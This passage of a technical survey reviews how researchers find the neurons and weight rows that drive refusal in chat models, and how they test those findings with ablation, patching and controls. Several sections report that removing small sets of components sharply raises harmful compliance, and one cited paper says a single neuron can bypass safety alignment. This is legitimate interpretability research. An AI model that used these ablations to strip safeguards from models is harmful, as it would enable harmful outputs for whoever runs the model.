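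Counts of changed answers are a poor test of additivity. In the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, Liu and colleagues found two neurons involved in correcting a user's false claims. Ablating one changed the model's answer on one prompt, ablating the other changed it on two, and ablating both changed it on five. They interpreted this as cooperation between the neurons, but an answer changes only when the logit gap crosses zero. If a prompt has a gap of 1.0 and each neuron contributes 0.6, removing only one neuron doesn't change the answer but removing both does, even though their effects on the gap add exactly.

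## Scores from activation differences between prompts or between models

Several methods rank neurons mainly by their activations, without gradients or interventions. Some compare two versions of a model, and others compare two kinds of prompt. These scores are quick to compute, but a neuron can respond strongly to harmful requests without affecting the answer.

### Comparing a model before and after safety training

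Chen and colleagues looked for neurons whose activations changed during safety training. They made their own checkpoints from the base versions of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. For each model, they used SFT on ShareGPT, a collection of about 110,000 conversations between people and chatbots, to make an unaligned checkpoint, then DPO on about 42,500 harmlessness comparisons to make an aligned one.

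For both stages they used (IA)³, a training method that leaves the model's weights alone and learns a multiplier for each neuron's activation. Every neuron therefore keeps its output vector, so it makes sense to compare the same neuron across checkpoints. Its change score is

$$S_n=\sqrt{\text{average over all answer positions of }\big(a_n^{\text{SFT}}-a_n^{\text{DPO}}\big)^2}$$

Both models processed the same text, a prompt followed by the SFT model's answer, so the score doesn't reflect differences in wording. The 200 prompts gave about 40,000 activations per neuron. The NeurIPS version of the study, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, calls the method inference-time activation contrasting.

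The change score has no sign and doesn't measure any effect on the output, so Chen and colleagues tested the top neurons separately. Ordinary activation patching examines one prediction, but they wanted to judge whole answers. Their dynamic activation patching therefore repeats three steps for every token:

1. Run the DPO model on the text so far and record the activations of the selected neurons.
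2. Run the SFT model on the same text, replacing its activations for those neurons with the recorded ones.
3. Add the token that the patched model predicts to the text.

They patched the 20,000 neurons with the highest change scores, which made up 5.7% of the neurons in Llama-2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. They report that this restored over 90% of the DPO model's safety performance, as measured by a separate model that scores how unsafe an answer is. Their scores on four sets of harmful prompts also show how much of the improvement from SFT to DPO the patch recovered:

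| Test set | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 102% | 97% | 81% |
| RedTeam | 104% | 87% | 67% |
| HarmBench | 81% | 82% | 71% |
| JailbreakLLMs | 80% | 74% | 77% |

By this measure, the 90% figure fits Llama-2 and Mistral on BeaverTails, the main test set, but is too high for most of the other results. The effect is still large, and patching random neurons from the same layers had no effect. The effect faded quickly when the team patched blocks of 20,000 neurons from further down the ranking, so in these models, neurons with larger activation changes were also more causally important.

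Because (IA)³ could change only the neurons' multipliers, patching every neuron would have reproduced the DPO model exactly. The experiment therefore shows that a small share of the neurons accounts for most of the change, but not that neurons matter more than attention heads. Chen and colleagues did not test full fine-tuning, which can also change the heads. The change may also be less concentrated for other behaviours. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues attribute only 2.5–24% of DPO's effect on toxicity to the "toxic neurons" that earlier work had credited with it.

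The neurons that changed most had no obvious connection with safety. Chen and colleagues looked up the tokens that these neurons' output vectors favour and found food words, conjunctions and closing brackets. Perturbation probing would probably miss many of these neurons, because it requires a neuron to directly promote the opening words of a refusal.

### Why the result depends on the reference checkpoint

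Comparing the DPO model with the SFT model can reveal only what DPO changed. ShareGPT contains some refusals, so the SFT models were safer than the base models before DPO began. On BeaverTails, SFT accounted for 33% of the improvement from base to DPO in Llama-2, 50% in Mistral and 63% in Gemma.

A neuron that learned its role during SFT can therefore have a change score close to zero. Suppose its activation on harmful prompts is 0.4 in the base model, 3.1 after SFT and 3.2 after DPO. Comparing SFT with DPO gives it a score of only 0.1, although ablating it in the finished model would remove an activation of 3.2. The score identifies the neurons that one training stage changed, which may not be the ones that produce refusal in the finished model.

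Using the base model as the reference would cover every stage of fine-tuning, but it would also pick up changes in tone, formatting and everything else that distinguishes a chat model from a base model. Chen and colleagues tried several pairs of checkpoints and found that patching worked reasonably well with all of them. This suggests that the choice of pair isn't critical for transferring safety from one model to another, but different pairs could still produce different lists of neurons.

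Someone analysing a public model can often compare only the base and finished models, because many developers don't release the checkpoints in between. If the developer used full fine-tuning, a neuron's input weights and output vector may have changed. The neuron may then have a different function in each model, and the difference between its activations would be hard to interpret.

### An explanation for the trade-off with helpfulness

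Safety training can make a model less helpful, an effect researchers call the alignment tax. To see whether neurons could explain it, Chen and colleagues applied DPO separately to seven preference datasets and ranked the neurons that each one changed. The safety and helpfulness rankings were very similar, while the rankings for reasoning and information extraction resembled them much less. About 15,000 neurons were on both the harmlessness and helpfulness lists.

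Chen and colleagues then copied the activations of these shared neurons from the helpfulness-trained model into the safety-trained one. In Llama-2-7B, this raised the helpfulness score by 9.3 but also raised the harm score by 9.7. Copying in the other direction lowered the harm score by 12.9 and the helpfulness score by 3.5. Mistral and Gemma showed the same pattern, so they conclude that safety and helpfulness involve many of the same neurons but depend on different activations of them.

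This is good evidence of a conflict in these models, though the training method may exaggerate it. Each neuron had only one multiplier, so training for safety and training for helpfulness had to adjust the same limited set of values. Full fine-tuning could also change what a neuron responds to or what it writes, which might let the model meet both goals with less conflict.

### Components that are active on every harmful prompt

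*Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requires only the finished model and a set of harmful prompts. (This is a different team from the one that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal.) The researchers define a neuron as a row or column of a weight matrix in the attention or feed-forward layers. They score each neuron by how much a layer's output would change without it, and keep those that exceed a threshold on every harmful prompt.

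For a neuron in this report's sense, removal would subtract $a_n v_n$ from the layer's output. The score is therefore just

$$|a_n|\,\lVert v_n\rVert$$

which an ordinary forward pass provides without any actual removal. It measures how much the neuron writes to the residual stream, but not whether the neuron pushes towards refusal. Because there is no comparison with harmless prompts, a neuron that is equally active on every request can also score highly.

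To test causation, Zhao and colleagues deactivated about 0.5% of the components in three chat models. The average rate of harmful compliance rose from 4.2% to 87.2% in Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 19.0% to 82.8% in Llama-3-8B and from 36.7% to 86.5% in Mistral-7B. Deactivating the same number of random components raised the rate by at most three percentage points. Average accuracy on general knowledge and arithmetic fell by one to three points.

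They then fine-tuned only the selected components on 50 examples of refusals. The harmful scores below are attack success rates averaged over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak.

| Model | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 93.5 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 65.5 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 70.8 | 4.5 |
| Llama-2-7B base | 98.8 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 100.0 | 13.5 |
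| Mistral-7B base | 100.0 | 13.8 |

This is a large improvement for a few minutes of training, and general accuracy did not suffer. It is weaker evidence that the method found the components responsible for safety, because the main comparison was with another training method, not with tuning the same number of randomly chosen components. The base models complied with nearly every harmful request before tuning, so the tuned components can't already have been producing reliable refusals.

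Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested how much the selection depends on the prompts. They ran the method with ten different sets of harmful prompts on each of four models, then divided the number of components selected with all ten sets by the number selected with at least one. The overlap was 0.48 to 0.62, which is fairly high for ten sets at once. It fell to between 0.14 and 0.19 when they removed the components that the same method selected on ordinary requests.

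The size of that fall shows that most of what looked like a stable set of safety components was also active on harmless requests. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the overlap fell from 0.62 to 0.16. For every 100 components on any list, 62 were on all ten. At least 55 of those 62 must also have been on the list for ordinary requests, since removing fewer could not have lowered the overlap that far. The same calculation gives at least 80% of the shared components in each of the other three models.

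Zhao and colleagues had seen this overlap matter in practice. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on arithmetic raised its harmful score from 0 to 41, and tuning the safety components beforehand reduced this only to 38. Tuning only the safety components that did not also rank highly on Wikipedia text reduced it to 26. They suggest that too few separate safety components remained to prevent the damage completely.

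The method also finds safety components in a different part of the network from most of the others. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, 77% of the selected components were in attention, and deactivating only those in the first ten layers almost completely broke refusal. Some of the attention share may come from the selection rule. According to Li and colleagues, the public code first takes the top 1,000 components from each attention matrix and the top 2,000 from each feed-forward matrix, then looks for those that recur on every prompt. In this model, the first step selects about 24% of the rows in an attention matrix but only 18% of the neurons in a feed-forward layer.

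### Comparing harmful and harmless prompts

Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, include the harmless comparison. Their contrastive neuron attribution averages a neuron's activation at the last prompt token over a harmful set $\mathcal P^+$ and a harmless set $\mathcal P^-$, then subtracts:

$$\delta_n=\frac{1}{|\mathcal P^+|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal P^+}a_n(x)-\frac{1}{|\mathcal P^-|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal P^-}a_n(x)$$

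They take the 0.1% of neurons with the largest absolute differences and exclude any that are among the most active on nearly every prompt.

This score is closely related to the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, which also comes from subtracting averages. Multiplying each neuron's $\delta_n$ by its output vector and summing over a layer gives exactly that layer's feed-forward contribution to the difference in the residual stream. Contrastive neuron attribution uses $\delta_n$ without the output vectors, so a neuron with a large difference and a tiny output vector can outrank one that contributes far more to the direction.

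Herring and colleagues ran the method on base and instruction-tuned versions of eight Llama and Qwen2.5 models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They tested the neurons from the tuned models by ablation on 100 harmful prompts:

| Instruction-tuned model | Refusal before | Refusal after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90% | 34% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86% | 18% |
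| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78% | 8% |

Refusal fell by more than half in six of the eight models, and average accuracy on MMLU stayed within one point. Nous Research writes in a post about the work, *Model Neuroscience*, that amplifying the neurons still degrades the output, and that the company can't yet explain why ablating them doesn't.

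The table probably overstates how much harmful help the models gave. Herring and colleagues used a keyword classifier to count refusals in a related test, and ablation can remove stock phrases without making the model comply, as it did in Qwen3-4B. They also had another language model rate the answers on a scale from refusal to full compliance. The ratings rose by an average of 31% for the Qwen models but only 6% for the Llama models. For Llama, the method may have found neurons that affect how a refusal is worded more than whether the model helps.

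A difference of averages also ignores how much a neuron's activation varies. A neuron that is always 0.3 higher on harmful prompts distinguishes them better than one that is 0.5 higher on average but fluctuates by 5. *NeST* (2026) instead selects neurons with logistic-regression probes, which are simple classifiers trained to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. The selection was fairly stable across two harmful datasets, though changing the random seed replaced some borderline or redundant neurons. Stability isn't evidence of a causal role. Eswar and colleagues found that ranking weight rows by mean activation was almost perfectly repeatable but did not track causal importance.

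### What the base models show

In base models, the same procedure found neurons that distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones, mostly in the last few layers. Changing their activations altered the content of the output but did not turn refusal on or off. Herring and colleagues asked two small base models about picking a lock and doubled the activations of these neurons. The models rephrased the question or started to answer it, whereas the tuned version of the Llama model refused more firmly. They conclude that fine-tuning turns an existing ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones into a mechanism for refusal.

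The doubling test is more informative than the ablation test because six of the eight base models refused less than 15% of the harmful prompts even before ablation, which left little refusal to remove. Ablation lowered refusal from 35.4% to 21.2% in Qwen2.5-72B, the largest base model and the one that refused most often, so this model may already have had a weak version of the mechanism before instruction tuning.

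Herring and colleagues compared the top 200 neurons in the base and tuned versions of two models. Only 17 neurons were on both lists for Llama-3.2-1B, and 28 for Qwen2.5-3B. The two lists covered much the same layers, but most of the individual neurons differed, so tuning did not simply give the same neurons a new function. Chen and colleagues had concluded that safety neurons already exist in the base model and that training makes use of them, but they trained with (IA)³, which could only rescale existing neurons. The low overlap suggests that ordinary instruction tuning does more than rescale them.

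The concentration in late layers also appears for tasks other than refusal. In the tuned Llama-3.2-1B, the last three layers held 87% of the top neurons for refusal, 86.5% for naming capital cities and 82.5% for subject-verb agreement. This may be because activations tend to be larger in later layers, which would give those neurons larger absolute differences whatever the task. Dividing each difference by the neuron's usual variation would test this.

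### Projecting each neuron's output onto the refusal direction

Chu and colleagues take account of what a neuron writes as well as how active it is. They start from 51 pairs of harmful and neutral prompts and let the model answer each one. For every layer $\ell$, they average the residual stream over each answer and subtract the neutral average from the harmful one, which gives a refusal direction $d_\ell$. A neuron's score is

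$$p_n=\bar a_n\,(v_n\cdot d_\ell)$$

where $\bar a_n$ is its average activation while the model answers harmful prompts. A high positive score means that the neuron pushes the stream towards the state it has during refusals. The method needs only prompts and the finished model, and it keeps the sign, so neurons that push the other way don't get onto the list.

As a test, Chu and colleagues multiplied the output of the top 1% of neurons by 1.5. Under an automated jailbreak attack, the share of safe answers rose from 27% to 88% in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 6% to 22% in Guanaco-7B. When they repeated the selection on random samples containing 80% of the pairs, the average Jaccard overlap between the resulting lists of neurons ranged from 0.72 to 0.91 across models. Any two such samples share most of their pairs, so the overlap is weak evidence of how the method would do with entirely new prompts.

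The neutral answers affect only the direction, not the activation in the formula. A neuron that is equally active during refusals and ordinary answers therefore still scores highly if its output vector aligns with the direction. The direction also reflects differences other than refusal, because a short apology differs from a page of instructions in length, tone and formatting. It describes the residual stream at only one layer, and later layers may transform the neuron's contribution before it reaches the output.

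Three hypothetical neurons show how much the scores can differ. Each has an output vector of length 1, and its alignment is the dot product of that vector with a refusal direction.

| | Neuron P | Neuron Q | Neuron R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation on harmful prompts | 3.2 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Activation on harmless prompts | 3.0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Activation on harmful prompts before DPO | 3.1 | 3.9 | 0.2 |
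| Alignment with refusal | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Change between checkpoints** (needs an earlier checkpoint) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| **Size of output** (needs harmful prompts) | 3.2 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| **Difference between prompts** (needs both kinds of prompt) | 0.2 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| **Projection** (needs both kinds of prompt and the answers) | 1.6 | 0 | 1.2 |

Neuron Q responds most strongly to harm and ranks first by size of output and by difference between prompts, but it writes nothing towards refusal. Projection ranks P first, although P behaves almost the same on harmless requests. Perturbation probing essentially multiplies the difference between prompts by the alignment, which gives 0.1 for P, 0 for Q and 1.08 for R. Q's score still leaves out any effect it has through later neurons.

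## Testing whether the selected neurons cause refusal

A high attribution score only predicts that a neuron affects refusal, so researchers have to test the prediction by intervention. Saying that a set of neurons causes refusal can mean that the set is necessary (removing it weakens refusal), sufficient (intervening on it alone produces the intended change) or specific (intervening on matched random sets doesn't have the same effect). A set can have one of these properties without the others, so a convincing study needs several tests.

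### What each test can show

Most studies start with dose-response ablation. Researchers remove the top-ranked neuron, then the top two, the top five and so on, and measure the refusal score each time. With a good ranking, the score falls steeply and then levels off, and the point where it levels off gives a rough estimate of how many neurons are in the set. Ablating many neurons is less informative, because removing enough of them damages any model. Liu and colleagues saw this in Llama-3.2-3B, which originally refused 12 of their prompts. Ablating 50 neurons turned 5 of the 12 refusals into answers that the team counted as compliance. Ablating 1,000 neurons turned all 12, but about half of the outputs were degraded, and some were nonsense.

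Ablation tests whether a neuron is necessary for refusal, but self-repair can hide the neuron's importance. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, looked for backup components in ten vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. After confirming a set of components, they fixed those components at their average values on safe prompts and repeated the whole search, for three rounds in all. The first round found only 38–78% of the components on the final lists for text. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three rounds added 76, 22 and 7 components. Each component is a single output of a weight matrix, so it corresponds to a row of weights and not strictly to a neuron.

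Patching the selected neurons' activations from a harmful prompt into a run on a harmless one tests whether those activations are sufficient to trigger refusal. If the model then refuses, they are, but the result doesn't show where the model detected the harm or that the model normally relies on these neurons alone.

Restoration starts from a harmful prompt that researchers have altered to weaken refusal, for example by scrambling the harmful word. They set the selected neurons back to their activations on the original prompt and measure how much of the lost refusal score returns:

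$$\text{restoration}=\frac{F_{\text{restored}}-F_{\text{altered}}}{F_{\text{original}}-F_{\text{altered}}}$$

A result of 100% means that the set can account for the whole difference between the two prompts, but that difference may be small. If the alteration lowers the score from 16 to 12, full restoration recovers 4 logits, whereas an ablation that removes 64% of the original score removes about 10. A restoration percentage can therefore be higher than an ablation percentage even when its effect in logits is smaller.

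A layer-matched control repeats the intervention on random neurons, with the same number in each layer as the selected set. Refusal neurons often cluster in late layers, where any disturbance is close to the output. If the random set has no effect, depth alone can't explain the effect of the selected neurons. However, this test is fairly easy to pass because most neurons do little on any given prompt. A stricter control would use random neurons with similarly large activations.

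Li and colleagues use controls more strictly. They patch 300 control components and count a candidate only if its effect clearly exceeds the spread of the control effects. They also correct for the number of candidates. Their screening leaves about 2,000 candidates per model, so testing them all at an uncorrected 5% threshold would let through about 100 by chance. That is more than the average of 88 components per model that they confirm for text.

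Held-out prompts test whether the neurons matter beyond the prompts used to find them. The results depend heavily on whether the held-out prompts come from the same collection as the original ones. When Li and colleagues searched Qwen2.5-VL-7B for components that help it refuse harmful images, they confirmed only one. Ablating it lowered refusal by 40 percentage points on held-out images from the same collection, but had no effect on a test set built from other sources. The component probably responded to something peculiar to that collection. For text, ablation lowered refusal by 9–33 points on held-out prompts from the same sources and by 2–21 points on a different collection.

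The remaining tests check for side effects. If an intervention increases refusal, researchers need to try harmless prompts, including ones that merely sound dangerous, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. If it reduces refusal, they need to check that the model still works. Common measures are accuracy on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. Good results make it less likely that refusal changed only because the intervention damaged the model, though they don't establish that the selected neurons cause refusal.

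### Fifty neurons in Qwen3-4B

Liu and colleagues applied many of these tests to the 50 neurons that perturbation probing had selected in Qwen3-4B from 16 harmful prompts:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Ablation, 16 identification prompts | Refusal score falls by 64% |
| Ablation, 200 held-out prompts | Refusal score falls by 56.6% |
| Ablation of 50 random neurons, same layers | Refusal score rises by 0.2% |
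| Ablation of 50 random neurons, early layers | Refusal score falls by 0.7% |
| Patching into harmless prompts | 89.5% of the gap explained; all 6 tested prompts refused |
| Restoration on scrambled prompts | 107.7% |

This is strong evidence that the 50 neurons affect the refusal score. The held-out prompts came from HarmBench, a standard collection, and the drop was similar across chemical and biological weapons, cybercrime, harassment and misinformation. More than a third of the score remained after ablation, though, so other components also contribute. The neurons are in the last fifth of the network, so the patching result does not rule out that earlier layers had already determined whether the model would refuse.

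Perturbation probing ranks neurons by their direct contribution to the difference between the original and scrambled prompts, and restoration measures how much of that same difference the selected neurons can reproduce. The restoration result therefore does not independently check whether scrambling was the right contrast. It is still useful evidence that the direct contributions predict real effects, because the test could have failed if attention heads had carried most of the difference.

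The set of 50 neurons seems considerably more reliable than the ranking within it. In the dose-response tests, the effect levelled off at about 37 neurons on the 16 identification prompts. On the held-out prompts, ablating the top 10 lowered the score by only 1.8%, the top 20 by 39.7% and the top 200 by 71.3%. But in a separate comparison of attribution methods on the same model, ablating the top 10 from perturbation probing lowered the score by 56.2%. A difference this large suggests that the order at the top depends heavily on the prompts, or that the two experiments used different lists.

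Liu and colleagues used random neurons as a control only for the score. They did not generate answers with random neurons ablated, because a shift of less than 1% in the score was unlikely to change any answers. This is reasonable, but it leaves their results on the wording of answers without a direct control.

### Why the same ablation gives both 12 of 14 and 3 of 520

The refusal score can't show whether the 50 neurons control refusal itself or only its wording. Liu and colleagues therefore classified the model's answers to 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench before and after the ablation. The kind of answer changed on 80% of them, mostly in these ways:

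| Change after ablation | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| From a stock refusal to a warning about harm | 296 | 57% |
| From a stock refusal to an unclear answer | 96 | 18% |
| From a stock refusal to compliance | 3 | 0.6% |

By this count, the ablation almost never produced harmful help, but on the identification prompts it flipped 12 of 14 refusals to "compliance". For the identification prompts, the team generated 60 tokens per answer and seems to have sorted the answers into only two classes, refusal and compliance. An answer that calls hacking illegal and lists the legal penalties contains no stock refusal, so it counts as compliance when there are only two classes, but as a warning in the larger test.

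Under the two-class rule, all three rows of the table would count as compliance. That would be 395 of the 520 answers in the larger test (76%), not far from 12 of 14 (86%). The two results therefore probably describe much the same behaviour, and "compliance" is a misleading name for most of it. This model still tended to warn about harm even after the ablation of 500 neurons, so the 50 neurons seem to control mostly the wording of a refusal.

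The count of 3 harmful answers is uncertain. Some of the 96 unclear answers began as an article or a short story on the requested topic, and Liu and colleagues consider the unclear class more worrying than the warnings. If all 96 had gone on to give harmful content, the total would be 99 answers, or 19%. There is also some error in the other direction, because the one answer they quote from the compliance class mainly explains that hacking voting systems is illegal.

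Li and colleagues counted refusals in two ways, with a language model that read each answer and with a list of 17 phrases. To measure how much the choice of method matters, they divided the drop in refusals found by the first method by the drop found by the second. A ratio near 0 means the ablation mostly removed the phrases, while a ratio near 1 means refusals and phrases disappeared at about the same rate. Across their ten models, the ratio ranged from 0.09 to 1.88. Qwen3-4B appears to be near the low end of this range, but Herring and colleagues found that in other models ablation also changed how fully the answers complied. The finding that refusal neurons control only the wording may therefore not apply to other models.

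### An audit of the scoring methods

In their July 2026 audit, Eswar and colleagues tested which scoring methods pick components that matter. For each of several methods, they zeroed the weight rows its ranking selected and measured the damage without any retraining. They did this first for general language ability and then for refusal.

At the language level, they zeroed the 30% of rows that a method ranked lowest and, separately, the 30% that it ranked highest. A good ranking should make the first intervention fairly harmless and the second one devastating. They also measured rank stability, the correlation between the scores that a method gives with 8 text samples and with 128. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, which has a perplexity of 10.6 before any rows are removed:

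| Method | Rank stability | Perplexity without the lowest-ranked 30% | Perplexity without the highest-ranked 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1,400,000 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8,320,000 |

Mean activation and Wanda gave the most stable rankings but were by far the worst at finding rows that the model could do without. Both depend on typical activation sizes, and Wanda also depends on weight sizes. These hardly change from one text sample to another, so each method gives nearly the same ranking every time, whether or not it is correct. LRP was the least stable of the four methods, yet removing the rows it ranked lowest did less than a hundredth of the damage caused by removing those that mean activation ranked lowest. This experiment is a good reason not to treat agreement between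 repeated runs as a sign that a list is right, as researchers often do.

Eswar and colleagues summarise each method by the difference between the two perplexities, which they call the validity gap. This is a rather crude measure, because a collapsed model's perplexity can be almost any huge number. The gap for integrated gradients is less than twice the gap for mean activation, even though removing the rows they rank lowest does about 1,400 times less damage, so the perplexity without the lowest-ranked rows is more informative.

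At this level, the team also ran a layer-matched control, which removed random rows but kept the number that each method had chosen in each layer. Removing the random rows matched to LRP raised perplexity to 459 on Llama and 649 on Qwen3-8B, compared with 830 and 724 for LRP's own rows. LRP's advantage in finding dispensable rows therefore seems to come from choosing the right layers rather than the right rows within them. Removing the rows chosen by integrated gradients raised perplexity to only 98 on Llama and 229 on Qwen, compared with 1,301 and 3,239 for its matched random rows.

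### Installing refusal by removing weight rows

A method can find rows that matter for language in general and still miss the ones that matter for refusal. At the second level, Eswar and colleagues therefore tried to make models refuse more by zeroing rows that promote compliance. They built each list of rows from 64 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts:

1. For each prompt, LRP or integrated gradients give every row $i$ a relevance $R_i$ for the margin between refusal and compliance openings. A negative relevance means that the row promotes compliance.
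2. Averaging $\max(0,-R_i)$ over the harmful prompts gives the row's compliance importance on harmful prompts. The same average over the harmless prompts gives its importance there.
3. Within each layer, the team converts these values to percentile ranks $r$ between 0 and 1.
4. They combine the ranks into a final score $S_i$ and zero the rows that score highest.

The final score is the contrast $C_i$ minus a penalty for rows that matter for predicting ordinary text:

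$$C_i=r_i^{\text{harmful}}-r_i^{\text{harmless}},\qquad S_i=C_i-\lambda\,r_i^{\text{text}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Three hypothetical rows show the effect with $\lambda=0.5$:

| | Row A | Row B | Row C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank on harmful prompts | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Rank on harmless prompts | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| Rank on ordinary text | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Contrast $C$ | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
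| Final score $S$ | 0.45 | −0.43 | 0.26 |

Row B promotes compliance most strongly on harmful prompts, but it does the same on harmless ones, so the contrast removes it. Row C has the best contrast but ranks below Row A because it is important for ordinary text. In one experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, the team zeroed 2% of the rows to increase refusal of hateful requests. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.3 to 0.5 increased refusal from 70.4% to 81.4% and lowered perplexity from 21 to 13.

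With the best settings, LRP, integrated gradients and a combination of the two raised this model's refusal of hateful and criminal requests to 82–95%. The edited models refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts, and perplexity rose by only 2–4. Eswar and colleagues chose the best of 36 settings for each case, apparently using the same prompts as for the reported results, so the figures are somewhat optimistic. Neighbouring settings gave refusal rates within about 10–20 percentage points of the best.

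The layer-matched controls show how much depended on the particular rows. For each kind of request, the team compared LRP's rows with the average of three random sets:

| Kind of request | Refusal with LRP's rows zeroed | Refusal with random rows zeroed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81.4% | 27.4% | 54.0 |
| Crime | 92.6% | 26.4% | 66.2 |
| Adult content | 49.8% | 4.3% | 45.5 |
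| Medical | 76.8% | 0.3% | 76.5 |
| Legal | 56.0% | 0.5% | 55.5 |

The differences, from 46 to 77 points, are far too large to be chance, though the team ran this control only for LRP on Llama-3.1-8B. Zeroing random rows itself lowered refusal of hateful requests from 48.8% to 27.4%, so LRP's advantage over the control is 54 points but its improvement over the unedited model is only about 33. Reporting only the difference from a random control can therefore make an intervention look more effective than it was.

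Mean activation failed here too, as zeroing the rows it selected lowered refusal instead of raising it. Eswar and colleagues explain that these rows were highly active, but almost equally so on harmful and harmless prompts, and that some of them supported refusal.

The edits that did install refusal also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, the refusal rate rose from about 30% to 57–88%. The matched harmless prompts had not revealed this problem, because they were easier to recognise as harmless and the model rarely refused them. An edit aimed at hateful requests made the model refuse 78% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, which shows that it made the model more cautious in general.

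The edits also reduced mathematical ability. The unedited model solved 51% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and the edits for hate and crime lowered that score by 22–34 points. This loss did not show up in perplexity, which had barely changed. Zeroing random rows lowered the score even more, by 43–50 points in the comparable runs, which suggests that much of the damage comes from zeroing so many rows at once. For medical and legal requests, installing refusal with LRP required removing 10% of all rows, after which the model solved none of the problems.

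### Different lists that both work

The rows selected by LRP and those selected by integrated gradients both installed refusal, but they were largely different rows. The Jaccard overlap between the two methods' top 1% of rows was 3–6% for every model and kind of request, which means each list shared about 6–11% of its rows with the other. Two random lists of this size would have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.5%, so the agreement is well above chance but very low.

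For example, suppose a model's refusal score on a harmful prompt is −3, and eight rows each contribute −1 to it. If the effects add, zeroing any four of the eight raises the score to 1, and the model refuses. One method could pick four of the rows and another method the other four. Zeroing either set would be sufficient to install refusal, so neither set is necessary or the only mechanism.

Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal occupies a redundant part of the network. But they zeroed only the rows that suppress refusal, so their result shows redundancy only among those rows. The rows that produce refusal could be fewer or more tightly connected.

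In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a mask to select a small set of feed-forward weight rows that produces refusal. The model should refuse harmful requests when all other feed-forward rows are switched off, and comply when only the selected rows are switched off. Independent searches at the same stage of training found sets with an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.26, yet each set could produce refusal. This is evidence that the rows behind refusal are redundant too.

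The selected sets may be different ways of getting a refusal out of the network rather than copies of what it normally does. When Yu and colleagues removed one set from each of three models, refusal fell to below 1%, which would be surprising if the models kept other complete refusal mechanisms in reserve. Their training objective also has no term for answering harmless questions, so a selected set could satisfy it by refusing everything. On its own, each set refused 100% of the harmful test prompts, whereas the full base models refused only 16–48%.

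At the other extreme, Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) report in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* that intervening on a single neuron can bypass refusal.

The lack of a unique set matters more for some purposes than for others. Eswar and colleagues do not claim that their rows are necessary, and argue that safety editing only needs rows that are sufficient and specific. A developer who wants a model to refuse more can use either list if the side effects are acceptable. Monitoring refusal during later fine-tuning is harder, because the behaviour could change through rows that are not on the list. To find out how likely that is, a developer could ablate the components one method selects and then test whether the components from another method still affect refusal.

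## Which method wins on which model

To compare four methods, Liu and colleagues used each one to rank the neurons in six models, ablated the top 10 and then the top 50, and measured the change in the refusal gap. Comparing the methods' lists wouldn't show which works better, because two methods can select largely different components that both change refusal.

### The six-model comparison

The table gives the percentage change in the refusal gap, so a larger drop means the method found neurons with more effect. Bold marks the best method wherever Liu and colleagues named one.

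| Model | Neurons ablated | Plain gradient | Gradient × activation | Integrated gradients (IG) | Perturbation probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 10 | +31.6 | +13.4 | −2.1 | +4.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10 | −10.0 | −37.4 | −40.7 | **−56.2** |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | −5.5 | −27.6 | **−31.5** | −26.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10 | −12.6 | −37.8 | −48.5 | **−50.7** |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10 | **−18.7** | +15.1 | +4.5 | +3.6 |
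| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | −12.1 | **−25.2** | −22.2 | −10.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 50 | −31.6 | −29.6 | −29.8 | −29.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50 | −51.7 | −45.1 | −37.5 | **−61.2** |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | −37.4 | −46.7 | **−63.0** | −56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50 | −40.8 | −54.6 | **−64.1** | −58.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50 | −20.8 | −40.3 | **−49.4** | −33.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50 | −38.2 | −41.5 | **−43.4** | −30.2 |

Liu and colleagues interpret this as a difference between model families, with perturbation probing working best on Qwen and gradient methods working best on Llama. They also say that the RLHF recipe determines which method works best.

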